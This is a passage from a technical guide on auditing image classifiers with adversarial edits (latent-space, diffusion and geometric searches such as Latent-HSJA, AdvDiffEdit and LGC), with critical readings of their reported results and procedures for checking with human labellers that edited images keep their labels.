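
A rotation has only one setting, the angle. If the auditor turns a picture from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right in steps of one degree, she needs 60 queries and can report the smallest angle that flips the decision. If she also shifts the picture by up to 10 pixels horizontally and vertically, in steps of two, there are 121 positions for each of the 61 angles (including zero), or 7,381 combinations. That is practical for a few pictures but not for a thousand.

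These searches need only hard labels and can cover nearly their whole range. If the label stays the same at all 60 angles, any flip the auditor missed must lie between two of them. No pixel search in 150,528 dimensions comes close to that coverage. But rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which she has to fill or crop, so she should also submit the unrotated picture with the same crop to check that the crop didn't cause the flip.

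Colour works the same way, with hue and saturation as the settings. Wang and Cullina compared their method with two colour attacks, ColorFool and Natural Color Fool, which each flipped ResNet-50's decision on about 90% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Both attacks used more than hard labels. Wang and Cullina list them as using probabilities, and Collins and colleagues count Natural Color Fool among the attacks that use gradients. A hard-label auditor would have to search the colour settings by trial and error and would probably find fewer flips.

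### Searching a generator's latent space

An image generator is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The set of all possible latent vectors is the generator's latent space. In a well-trained generator, a small change to the vector usually produces a slightly different but still plausible picture, so the auditor can change the vector instead of the pixels.

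Zhao and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of a generator and a critic, and the generator learns to make pictures that the critic can't tell from real ones. They trained one on 60,000 handwritten digits, with 64 numbers in each latent vector, and trained a second network, the inverter, to find the latent vector for a given picture. If I(x) is the latent vector of the original picture x, G is the generator and f is the classifier, the search looks for the vector z that

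minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The method draws 5,000 random vectors within a distance of 0.01 of I(x), generates a picture from each and submits the pictures to the classifier. If none flips the decision, it widens the range by another 0.01 and draws again. Once some vectors flip the decision, it keeps the one closest to I(x).

The edits are easy to describe. In one case, a slightly thicker bottom stroke and a thinner stroke above it made a network classify a digit as a 2. In another, a fainter vertical stroke made LeNet, an early digit-recognition network, classify a 5 as a 3. An auditor can use such edits to guess what the classifier relies on, but she still has to test that guess.

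However, the search needs a very large number of queries. On 100 digits, the flips against LeNet were at an average latent distance of 1.61. At 0.01 a round, reaching that distance takes about 160 rounds, or 800,000 queries. A coarse-to-fine version ran about four times as fast, but even 200,000 queries would far exceed the query budgets of recent pixel attacks.

Zhao and colleagues also used the latent distance to compare classifiers. A small random forest, a classifier built from decision trees, classified 90.45% of test digits correctly, and its decisions flipped at an average distance of 1.24. LeNet classified 98.71% correctly and needed a larger change than the forest on 78 of the 100 digits. Across 80 digit classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to need larger changes. However, the unit of distance depends on the generator, so an auditor who has trained a different generator can't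 compare its distances with a value such as 1.61.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of churches and towers. The edits that turned "church" into "tower" sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case changed a tree into a tower. If the picture now contains a tower, "tower" may well be the right answer. They acknowledge that their method relies on small latent changes keeping the correct label, and that large changes sometimes alter it.

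### Latent-HSJA

A better search needs far fewer queries. In *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, Na, Ji and Kim (2022) introduced Latent-HSJA, which runs HopSkipJump on latent vectors instead of pixels. Their generator, StyleGAN2, makes faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. For a targeted attack on a face classifier, they encode one photograph of the source person and one of the target person as latent vectors. HopSkipJump starts from the target's vector and moves it towards the source's, while keeping the generated face classified as the target.

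Na and colleagues used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) to measure how similar the result looked to the original. LPIPS runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses at several layers. It then combines the differences using weights fitted to people's judgements of which image patches look alike. Despite its name, LPIPS measures difference, so identical pictures score 0.

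On a classifier that identifies 307 celebrities, Latent-HSJA reached an LPIPS of 0.119 after 1,000 queries, compared with 0.287 for ordinary HopSkipJump (lower is better). By 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump was ahead, with 0.029 compared with 0.049 for Latent-HSJA. HopSkipJump also had the better face-similarity score at 20,000 queries, both on this classifier and on a gender classifier, where the two methods nearly tied on LPIPS. Latent search is therefore useful mainly when the query budget is small.

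The comparison also favours Latent-HSJA. Na and colleagues measured similarity to the generator's inexact reconstruction of each photograph instead of to the photograph itself. They tested only photographs whose reconstruction kept the classifier's original label, so faces that the generator rendered badly were less likely to be included. They also concede that some results were unusable despite a small latent distance.

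With Clarifai's permission, they also tried the attack on the company's service, using five pairs of faces and about 20,000 queries per pair. Brendel and colleagues had earlier attacked Clarifai's celebrity model. The average LPIPS was 0.125, and they concluded that the service was more robust than their own classifier, but five pairs are too few to support that. At the price they quote, $0.001 a query, each attack cost about $20.

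An auditor who has no photograph of the target can start from a generated face. Na and colleagues generated 80,000 random faces with a generator trained on a different set of photographs, and the classifier assigned at least one face to 305 of its 307 celebrities. With only 1,000 random faces, it assigned at least one to 183. Na and colleagues don't count these faces as adversarial examples, because a random face may really resemble the celebrity it was assigned to.

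### Editing by adding and removing noise

GANs work best on a single kind of picture, such as faces, while diffusion models cover far more. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines a diffusion model as one that learns to reverse a gradual noising process. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The survey lists eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers. Wang and Cullina note that most existing methods need probabilities or gradients.

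To edit an existing photograph with a technique called SDEdit, the auditor adds noise only part of the way and then uses the model to remove it. The model replaces the details that the noise destroyed with plausible ones, which may differ from the originals. More noise allows bigger changes. Wang and Cullina call the amount of noise the strength, t, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The noise goes into a latent vector in this case too. An autoencoder, a pair of networks, turns the photograph into a latent vector z₀ and can turn vectors back into pictures. The noisy vector is

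z_t = α z₀ + σ ε,

where ε is random noise, σ = √(1 − α²), and α shrinks as t grows. Suppose that α is 0.8, so σ is 0.6. A latent value of 1.0 with a noise draw of 0.5 becomes 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the model guesses the noise to be 0.4, it estimates the clean value as (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8 = 1.075. With a perfect guess it would have recovered 1.0 and nothing would have changed. The edit comes from the model's errors, and different noise produces different errors.

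### The AdvDiffEdit loop

AdvDiffEdit, Wang and Cullina's method, searches for noise that leads to a wrong label:

1. **Add noise.** It encodes the photograph and mixes in a random draw of noise, at first with t = 0.3.
2. **Query a one-step estimate.** Full denoising takes many steps, so the method runs the diffusion model once, as in the calculation above, decodes the estimated clean picture and submits it. It tries up to 50 draws and keeps the first that flips the decision.
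3. **Refine the noise.** It makes small random changes to that draw. A change survives only if the decision stays flipped and the estimated picture moves closer to the photograph in ℓ2 distance.
4. **Denoise fully.** The model removes the refined noise step by step. A text prompt can guide it, and the method weakens this guidance if the flip starts to disappear.
5. **Check again.** It submits the finished picture and stops if the decision is still flipped.
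6. **Change t.** If the full denoising has undone the flip, the method lowers t and continues from the new picture. If none of the 50 draws worked, it raises t, up to a limit of 0.6. After five passes it gives up.

Wang and Cullina's default schedule starts at a strength of 0.3, where very few searches succeed. For most photographs the strength therefore has to go up first, although they describe the schedule as coarse to fine, with large edits followed by small ones. A later pass may start from a picture that an earlier pass has already changed. The limit of 0.6 applies to each pass separately, so the changes can add up.

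The method's query count is unclear. Five passes, each with 50 draws, 50 refinement queries and one final check, make at most 505 queries, but Wang and Cullina report roughly 1,000 per image. Checks during denoising may account for some of the difference. Elsewhere they write that refinement alone typically adds about 1,000. An auditor who uses the method should keep her own count of every query.

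### Results on 1,000 photographs

Wang and Cullina edited 1,000 ImageNet photographs to attack ResNet-50, then tested the edited photographs on three other networks to measure transfer. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each network misclassified.

| Attack | Access | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-B | Swin-B | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | hard labels, 20,000 queries | 93.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 126.0 | 0.052 |
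| HopSkipJump | hard labels, 5,000 queries | 92.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 115.0 | 0.043 |
| AdvDiffEdit | hard labels, about 1,000 queries | 96.8 | 71.8 | 56.4 | 50.3 | 68.2 | 0.144 |
| ColorFool | probabilities | 90.4 | 41.6 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 72.3 | 0.231 |
| Natural Color Fool | probabilities | 89.6 | 71.4 | 37.8 | 21.6 | 70.9 | 0.383 |

The success rates are for saved pictures. HopSkipJump's pictures always end just across the decision boundary, but its success rate is below 100%, probably because rounding to the 256 levels of an image file pushed some of them back across it. Auditors should always resubmit the saved file to check that it still flips the decision.

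The biggest difference is in transfer. HopSkipJump's 5.3% to 10.5% may not be transfer, because Collins and colleagues found that nine classifiers got between 2.9% and 10.9% of a similar set wrong without any edits. AdvDiffEdit's 50.3% to 71.8% is far above that. Wang and Cullina believe that the edits change features that many networks share. Some edits may also have changed what the picture shows, in which case all the networks would be right to change their answer. Transfer rates can't distinguish the two explanations.

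In a further test, images made to fool ViT-B were sent to systems with defences. Three cleaned up the input before classifying it, and four had been trained on adversarial examples. AdvDiffEdit's images fooled these systems 46.3% to 67.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% to 17.7% for HopSkipJump's. AdvDiffEdit had its highest success rate against DiffPure, a cleaning method that itself adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model.

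AdvDiffEdit has only a narrow lead over HopSkipJump in pixel distance, with a mean ℓ2 distance of 62.1 against 71.4 at about 1,000 queries. HopSkipJump reached 10.9 by 20,000 queries, whereas AdvDiffEdit stops at its first success. On a 224 by 224 image, a distance of 62.1 means that each color value typically changes by about 41 steps out of 255. Even the narrow lead is doubtful, because other teams got much smaller distances from HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries on the same type of network, such as Chen and colleagues' median of 9.75.

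HopSkipJump has a lower LPIPS than AdvDiffEdit (0.043 against 0.144), although it used about five times as many queries. AdvDiffEdit has a much lower FID, or Fréchet inception distance. A low LPIPS means that a picture resembles its original, while a low FID means that a collection of pictures resembles the reference photographs as a group. To calculate FID, both collections are run through a network called Inception, and the averages of its outputs and how those outputs vary together are compared. For a single output value, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Because FID is calculated over the whole collection, one absurd picture in a thousand would barely affect it.

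FID also depends on the reference collection. In *NatADiff*, Collins and colleagues got 58.0 for unedited photographs compared with ImageNet's validation set. Wang and Cullina write that they compared the edited images with the originals, in which case unedited images would score 0. But their figures for three attacks both teams tested are within two points of those in *NatADiff*, so they may also have used a larger reference set. If so, AdvDiffEdit's 68.2 is only about 10 points worse than the score for unedited photographs.

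### How strong the edits have to be

Wang and Cullina also varied the limit on t. Without refinement, AdvDiffEdit succeeded on 5.6% of images with a limit of 0.3, 35.5% with 0.4, 75.4% with 0.5 and 97.3% with 0.6. Nearly two thirds of the successes at the highest limit therefore needed a strength above 0.4. These edits aren't small, though the pictures may look natural, and Wang and Cullina warn that high noise levels visibly change what a picture shows.

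These rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. At each strength the method can try 50 random edits, and it needs only one to flip the decision. Wang and Cullina don't report how often a single random edit flips it. An auditor can measure this by submitting one unselected edit per photograph at each strength. If 20% of these edits flip the decision, the classifier is unstable under ordinary re-rendering, which is more worrying than a flip that took 50 attempts.

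Refinement improves the pictures but undoes some of the flipped decisions. With about 1,000 refinement queries, success at the 0.6 limit fell from 97.3% to 93.7%. This is probably because refinement moves the estimated picture closer to the photograph, and so closer to the decision boundary, where the full denoising can push it back across.

### Whether a flip survives denoising

Wang and Cullina argue informally that flips found on the one-step estimate should persist in the finished picture. Their argument relies on a margin, m(z), defined as the distance from picture z to the nearest picture that flips the decision. They treat m(z) ≥ 0 as the sign of a flip, but a distance is never negative, so every picture meets this condition, including the unedited photograph. The safety buffer they require makes the problem worse, because m is 0 for any picture that already flips the decision and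 large only for pictures far from any flip.

The argument works with a signed margin, s(z). If a picture z flips the decision, s(z) is the distance from z to the nearest picture that keeps the original label. If z doesn't flip the decision, s(z) is minus the distance to the nearest picture that does. Suppose that full denoising changes s by at most Δ(t). If s is greater than Δ(t) for the estimate, it is greater than 0 for the finished picture, so the flip survives. For example, if the estimate is 3 units inside the wrong region and Δ(t) is 2, the finished picture is at least 1 unit inside. If refinement has brought the estimate to 0.5 units from the boundary, the flip may not survive.

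Wang and Cullina also make a slip when they describe Δ(t) as nonincreasing in t. Since Δ(0) = 0 and Δ can't be negative, it would then be zero at every strength. Their argument needs a gap that grows with t, and they use Δ that way. This assumption is reasonable, since Collins and colleagues note that one-step estimates are usually worse than pictures made step by step, and less noise leaves less to estimate.

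Even the repaired version gives an auditor little to rely on, because she sees only whether s is positive, not how large it is, and nobody has measured Δ(t). Wang and Cullina also argue that if noise works at one strength, it keeps working at slightly lower ones, but each pass of their algorithm draws new noise and starts from a changed picture. The final check in step 5 is the only real evidence that a flip has survived.

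### Latent Geometric Chords

Latent-HSJA and AdvDiffEdit both submit pictures that a network has redrawn completely, so some of the difference from the photograph has nothing to do with the flip. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid most of this with a subtraction. Their attack, LGC, decodes the original latent vector z_s and the altered one z, and adds only the difference to the photograph x₀:

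x = x₀ + G(z) − G(z_s),

with values outside the allowed range cut off. Suppose that a pixel value is 0.50 in the photograph, 0.46 after encoding and decoding, and 0.48 after the latent change. An ordinary latent attack would submit 0.48. LGC adds the difference of 0.02 and submits 0.52. If z equals z_s, the result is exactly the original photograph, so the search can make the change as small as the boundary allows. It moves through latent space along semicircles, as CGBA does among pixel values.

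In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs, LGC's mean ℓ2 distance was 7.3 after 1,000 queries and 2.4 after 10,000, compared with 29.0 and 4.7 for HopSkipJump. LGC's LPIPS fell from 0.049 to 0.015. According to the abstract, LPIPS is below 0.01 at 5,000 queries, but the untargeted results at that budget range from 0.010 to 0.019. On a vision transformer, CGBA made smaller changes than LGC, with an ℓ2 distance of 1.7 after 10,000 queries compared with LGC's 3.1.

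For a given photograph, z_s is fixed and only z can vary, so the search has at most k dimensions. Khine and colleagues claim that the subtraction doubles this number to 2k, but their proof covers differences between any two decoded pictures and gives 2k only as an upper limit. The improvement more likely comes from starting at the real photograph instead of a flawed copy.

Two of their comparisons need care. For targeted attacks, LGC needs a latent vector that gives the target label. If the first attempt fails, Khine and colleagues adjust the vector to reduce a cross-entropy loss, which requires more than hard labels. In their test on faces, the figures for HopSkipJump and Latent-HSJA are identical to those published by Na and colleagues, so Khine and colleagues evidently copied them instead of running the attacks again. They call the similarity score structural similarity, which compares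 local brightness, contrast and pattern, but Na and colleagues took their score from work on face recognition. LGC's 0.9999 and Latent-HSJA's 0.811 after 10,000 queries may therefore measure different things.

LGC may not test visible cues at all. Khine and colleagues describe its changes as semantic, meaning that they affect what the picture shows. But an ℓ2 distance of 2.4 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture changes each colour value by about 1.6 steps out of 255, which nobody would see. Concentrated in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, the same distance would change each value by about 35 steps, which could be visible, so the auditor should check where the change is. If it is spread thinly across the picture, LGC is better described as a pixel attack restricted to the patterns that one decoder can produce, much like the low-frequency attacks. It can then still measure robustness to small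 changes, but it can't show that the classifier depends on a colour, a texture or a background.

Collins and colleagues found the same problem in diffusion attacks that follow a classifier's gradient. Pictures made with and without the gradient looked almost identical, but only those made with it fooled the classifier. The diffusion model had in effect hidden an ordinary pixel perturbation in a natural-looking picture. To avoid this, they averaged the classifier's output over transformed copies of the picture, because rotations, crops and shifts tend to destroy pixel perturbations.

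A hard-label auditor can adapt this idea with perhaps ten queries. She submits slightly cropped and rotated copies of the edited picture and, as a control, of the original. If the classifier labels most copies of the edited picture correctly, the flip probably depended on an exact pixel pattern. Khine and colleagues report neither this kind of test nor human ratings.

### What the generators cannot produce

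A search can find a weakness only if the generator can produce an image that reveals it. StyleGAN2, trained on faces, is no use for testing a road sign classifier. Zhao and colleagues say their results depend on the quality of the generator and the inverter, and they mention doubts about whether GANs learn the full range of their training images. If a face generator rarely produces scars or headscarves, an audit that uses it can't establish whether these features affect the classifier.

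AdvDiffEdit handles many more subjects, but its random noise affects the whole picture, so the auditor can't change the background and leave the shark alone. The method also rarely finds small edits. LGC finds tiny changes but doesn't replace objects or scenery. Its autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, also worked on faces and photographs of places, probably because the attack uses only small differences from it. None of these studies tested medical scans.

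The choice of generator can also change the measured robustness. When Khine and colleagues replaced their usual autoencoder with one based on ResNet-50, LGC's mean distance after 10,000 queries rose from 6.3 to 10.9 in targeted attacks on the vision transformer. The classifier was the same in both tests, but an auditor who had only the second autoencoder would have reported it as considerably more robust.

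Encoding and decoding a photograph can flip the classifier's decision even without an edit. Before any search, the auditor should submit the unedited reconstruction of each photograph and set aside the photographs whose label changes. She should also report how many she set aside, because failing on slightly blurred copies is itself a weakness in the classifier.

Gaps are hardest to notice when the generator and the classifier learned from similar photographs. If nearly all the sharks in those photographs were in water, the classifier may have learned to rely on water to recognize them, and the generator will seldom produce a shark on sand, which would expose the error. A failed search therefore doesn't show how the classifier would label a shark on sand. To test that, the auditor has to find such a photograph or make one by hand.

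## Checking that an edited image still shows the same thing

A flipped decision is an error only if the edit left the correct label unchanged. Zhao and colleagues' search may have changed the correct label when it turned churches into towers. To check, an auditor has to ask people, and the result depends heavily on which question she asks.

### What an audit requires of an edited image

Papers on realistic edits often merge label preservation with plausibility, which means that the edited image looks like a picture the system might receive in ordinary use. Some also include the requirement that nobody notices the edit.

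A cat photograph converted to black and white still shows a cat and is plausible, but a viewer may well notice that the colour was removed. If a generator replaces the cat with a realistic dog, the picture is plausible and a viewer who never saw the original will notice nothing, but the label has changed. A cat with bright green fur keeps its label, but the picture is implausible and viewers will notice the edit.

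Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, drew similar distinctions by asking what real attackers need. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. An attacker who hides a voice-assistant command in an advertisement may need the sound to seem innocent. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which the attacker's version had to be indistinguishable from an original.

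In any audit, the edited image must still belong to its original class. If the auditor wants to draw conclusions about ordinary use, the image must also be one that users might plausibly upload, so a picture of a green cat would rarely be suitable. The edit has to go unnoticed only if a person, such as a border officer, looks at the image and could intervene. Nobody does this for an automatic upload filter, so a visible edit that gets past it still counts as a failure of the filter.

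Wang and Cullina report FID and LPIPS scores for AdvDiffEdit, but neither metric measures whether an edit preserves the image's true label, and edited images can score well on both even when that label has changed.

### SCOOTER's definition

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, meaning one with no limit on pixel distance. It starts from an original image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier f gets right. P(y | x) is the share of people who would give x the label y, and R(x) is a person's rating of how real x looks. An edited image x′ has to meet three conditions:

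- The most common human label stays the same: argmax P(y | x′) = argmax P(y | x).
- The classifier's label f(x′) differs from that human label.
- The average of R(x′) is within a tolerance Δ of the average rating for original images.

An edited image can meet the first condition even when most people no longer see the original object in it. Suppose 95% of people call the original image a cat, but after the edit only 40% do, while 35% say fox and 25% say dog. The image still passes because "cat" is the most common answer. An auditor should require much stronger agreement.

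The rating condition compares edited images with the collection the originals came from, so blurry old photographs count as normal if the collection has many of them. Because people rate each picture without seeing its original, the condition partly tests whether the picture is plausible, as well as whether the edit goes unnoticed.

### How people rated six attacks

Fazlija and colleagues tested the rating condition on six attacks. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4 steps out of 255. They selected ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence, then cropped, replaced or removed those with watermarks, filters or other visible alterations. The final set had 2,966 photographs.

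Raters were recruited online and paid about £9 an hour. Each first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. In the main task, each rated 50 real and 50 modified pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more pictures were attention checks, some heavily distorted and some with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The 346 people who passed every stage gave 17,300 ratings of real pictures and 17,300 of modified ones.

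Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether two sets of pictures look equally real. An attack passes only if the data show that the two sets' average ratings are less than 0.2 points apart. An ordinary significance test can't show that the sets look equally real, because it may miss a difference if there are too few raters.

| Attack | Type of edit | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | GPT-4o rated as modified |
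|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | shifts all colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89% |
| cAdv | recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | recolours regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 89% |
| AdvPP | diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29% |
| ACA | diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61% |

No attack passed. Even AdvPP, the least noticeable, had a gap of 1.11 points, more than five times the margin. The exact margin hardly matters with a gap this large, but it would in a closer case. Fazlija and colleagues based the margin on how much the average rating for real pictures varied between random groups of 50 raters, which doesn't show how large a difference has to be to matter to people.

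Raters also doubted many real photographs, and they doubted them most in the AdvPP experiment, where the altered pictures were hardest to spot. A rating therefore depends partly on the other pictures in the batch, so an auditor can't compare her study's average with one from this table unless she also reports her raters' average for real pictures.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs as real. Rating 2,966 pictures cost about $5, compared with £215 for a study with people. GPT-4o caught most altered pictures from four attacks but missed 71% of those from AdvPP, so it is useful for rejecting obvious edits early but unreliable for approving subtle ones. It dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

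The automatic quality metrics did worse. A combined ranking from eight of them placed Natural Color Fool first and AdvPP second to last, although people found Natural Color Fool's edits the most obvious. The number of pictures may explain some of this, since Natural Color Fool succeeded on about 2,735 photographs and AdvPP on about 241, and Fréchet distance, the type of measure behind FID, tends to be higher for small collections. The best single metric was TOPIQ, which scores each picture against its original, but its correlation with the human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3.

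The study measured whether raters noticed a modification, but didn't ask them what the pictures showed. This is its main limit for an audit, because it leaves the label condition in the study's own definition untested. ACA's pictures may well have failed that condition, since Fazlija and colleagues describe them as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

The study also collected only about 2.5 ratings per altered picture on average, too few to establish how individual pictures look. None of the six attacks was a hard-label diffusion search like AdvDiffEdit. As Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge, the attacks may have needed cruder edits to fool the robust classifier than they would for an ordinary one.

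### Photographs with more than one right answer

Some flips are not errors, because the original photograph had several correct labels or was mislabelled. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. It found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contained nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A third of the images had more than one correct label. For example, one photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone.

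If an edit to that photograph changes the classifier's answer from "computer mouse" to "desk", the classifier is still right. An untargeted search counts any new label as a success, and the label of another object in the picture is probably among the easiest to reach. Photographs that show several objects are therefore likely to produce many of the quickest successes.

The share of images found to be ambiguous depends on the labelling procedure. Earlier relabelling projects found several labels in 11% to 22% of images, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to starting with an exhaustive search for objects. As *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) explains, ImageNet's original procedure found far fewer because annotators saw each image with one proposed category and only had to say whether it was present. When *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) showed annotators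 other categories in the same way, they chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of images.

Selecting pictures that classifiers get wrong raises the share with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimated that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from such pictures, had a wrong label. That is three times the share in ImageNet's validation set, although some of ImageNet-Hard's images come from other datasets. An adversarial search makes a similar selection because it keeps only the pictures where the classifier and the recorded label disagree.

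Before generating any edits, Fazlija and colleagues used the corrected labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* to remove every image with no ImageNet object or more than one, which left 39,394 of the 50,000. An auditor can apply the same filter, but she should still have people check the photographs she uses. Even if the classifier's prediction matches the recorded label, both may be wrong, because the classifier may have learned the same mistake from its training data.

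A classifier can also err by keeping its answer when an edit changes what the image shows, and an audit that looks only for changed answers would count this error as robustness. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes attacks that cause this error on handwritten digits. For one attack, which limited the number of changed pixels, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 images. Classifiers trained to resist small perturbations tended to agree with people less often on such images.

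### Whether adversarial changes sway people

Checking labels with people assumes that changes that fool a classifier don't also fool people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this by showing participants two nearly identical versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. One version had a perturbation that pushed neural networks towards "cat", and the other had one that pushed them towards "truck". Participants had unlimited time to choose the version that looked more like a cat.

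With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the version the networks favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to make the perturbations chose that version on 85.3%. The effect on people was small but reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. However, people made relatively few errors when classifying single pictures, even with changes of up to 16 steps.

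Larger changes caused more mistakes. When people had unlimited time to label images of cats and dogs changed by up to 32 steps, they chose the wrong animal 13.5% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues also turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size but removes most of its effect on networks. The error rate was then 8.9%, so most of the errors don't seem to depend on the adversarial pattern. Some pixel searches allow changes this large, including GuidedRay's targeted tests, which allow up to 51 steps, so their results also need a label check.

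Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate a machine's label, even for pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that the agreement is weak and partly reflects educated guesses from features such as colour, made easier by a short list of possible answers. Controlling for these factors reduced agreement to near chance.

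An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, but she should avoid asking people "cat or dog?". Those who can't tell would have to guess, and their guesses might lean towards the classifier's answer for reasons that have little to do with what the picture shows.

### A checking procedure

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with a strict rule for valid attacks. Several people would label each picture as a bird, a bicycle or "ambiguous / not obvious", and an attack would count only if they all agreed on the label and the classifier confidently gave the other one. An auditor can adapt this rule to more categories:

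1. Before the search, people mark every category they see in each starting photograph. The auditor keeps the photographs on which they agree that there is exactly one.
2. After the search, she mixes the flipped pictures with unaltered photographs and control edits, in random order. No labeller sees two versions of the same photograph, since the clearer one would give away the answer.
3. At least three people label each picture independently. The options include the original label, the classifier's new label, several similar categories, "something else" and "unclear". Labellers may choose more than one, and nobody tells them what the classifier answered.
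4. A flip counts as confirmed if everyone chooses the original label and nobody chooses the classifier's. If anyone answers "unclear", the picture is undecided. She rejects the rest.

Suppose a search flips 900 of 1,000 photographs, and the labellers confirm 630 flips, reject 180 and leave 90 undecided. The auditor should report a success rate of 63% to 72%, depending on how many of the undecided flips are valid. *Hard or Mislabeled?* treats unclear answers the same way. A rejected picture doesn't mean the classifier is robust on that photograph, because the search stopped at the first flip and might have found a valid one later. If the auditor has queries left, she can resume the search.

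The labellers make mistakes too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, one annotator judged labels that were known to be right or wrong, and accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If q is the share of pictures that labellers reject, a the share of unchanged pictures they wrongly reject, and b the share of changed pictures they wrongly accept, the corrected share of changed pictures is

(q − a)/(1 − a − b).

The auditor can estimate a from the unaltered photographs and b from pictures in which she replaced the object with something similar. With q = 20%, a = 2% and b = 29%, the corrected share is 26%. The correction improves the overall estimate but can't identify which pictures the labellers got wrong.

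Whether an edited picture looks real needs to be asked separately from whether it still matches its label. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested both. Majority votes of three workers matched the correct label for 99.2% of 4,800 altered pictures. Workers judged only 71% to 74% of altered pictures to be real, but the rate for unaltered pictures from the same generator was just 75%. An auditor who had asked only about realism might have thrown out a quarter of the pictures for a fault unrelated to the label. The label test was fairly easy, though, because it had only 12 categories.

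Specialists need to check edited medical images. Volkov and colleagues point out that a majority vote reduces random errors but not mistakes that all the labellers share. They also cite a finding that one expert label beats the average of ten crowd labels for fine-grained categories. That finding doesn't come from medical scans, but the reason for it should apply to them too. An edit might remove a faint shadow that separates a healthy scan from a diseased one, and ten laypeople would agree that nothing had changed. At least two specialists should therefore read each scan independently. If the original diagnosis came from a biopsy and not from anything visible in the scan, even specialists can't confirm that the edited scan keeps its label.

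Control edits show how much of the label change comes from editing alone. For each picture whose label flipped, the auditor edits another copy of the original photograph with the same generator, prompt and strength, but takes the first random draw without using queries to guide the edit. If AdvDiffEdit needed three passes to flip the decision, the control also gets three passes at the same strengths. Veerabadran and colleagues used upside-down perturbations as a similar control for pixel changes.

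If labellers reject 20% of the flipped pictures and 5% of the controls, the search is selecting for edits that change what the picture shows. If they reject 20% of each, the strength is too high for this kind of photograph, and she should lower it before searching again.

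## Testing whether a classifier relies on a particular visual cue

A confirmed flip shows that the classifier made an error, but not what caused it. Suppose an edit moves a shark from the sea to a beach, the classifier's answer changes from "shark" to "sea lion", and labellers agree that the picture still shows a shark. The missing water may have caused the error, but so may any other change in the picture.

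### Why one edit does not identify the cue

A generator that replaces sea with sand may also make the shark browner, sharpen its outline and soften the light. Any of these changes, alone or together, could have flipped the classifier's decision, so the most noticeable one isn't necessarily the cause.

The search adds a second problem because it keeps only the backgrounds that flip the decision. Suppose a new background does so on only 2% of attempts. A search that tries 50 independent backgrounds per photograph will still succeed on about 64% of photographs, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. An auditor who looks only at the successes would greatly overestimate how much the classifier depends on backgrounds.

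### The test, step by step

1. **Compare the two pictures.** People who don't know the classifier's answers list every difference they can see. The auditor also subtracts one picture from the other, which reveals changes that people miss.
2. **Apply each change alone.** She makes one new version of the original for each difference, such as the same grey shark on sand, or a browner shark in the sea, and submits it.
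3. **Undo each change alone.** She starts from the edited picture and restores one feature at a time, for example by putting the water back but leaving the shark brown.
4. **Repeat on fresh images.** She applies the suspected change to photographs that played no part in the search.
5. **Compare with control edits.** She makes random edits of the same size to the same photographs and counts how often they flip the decision.

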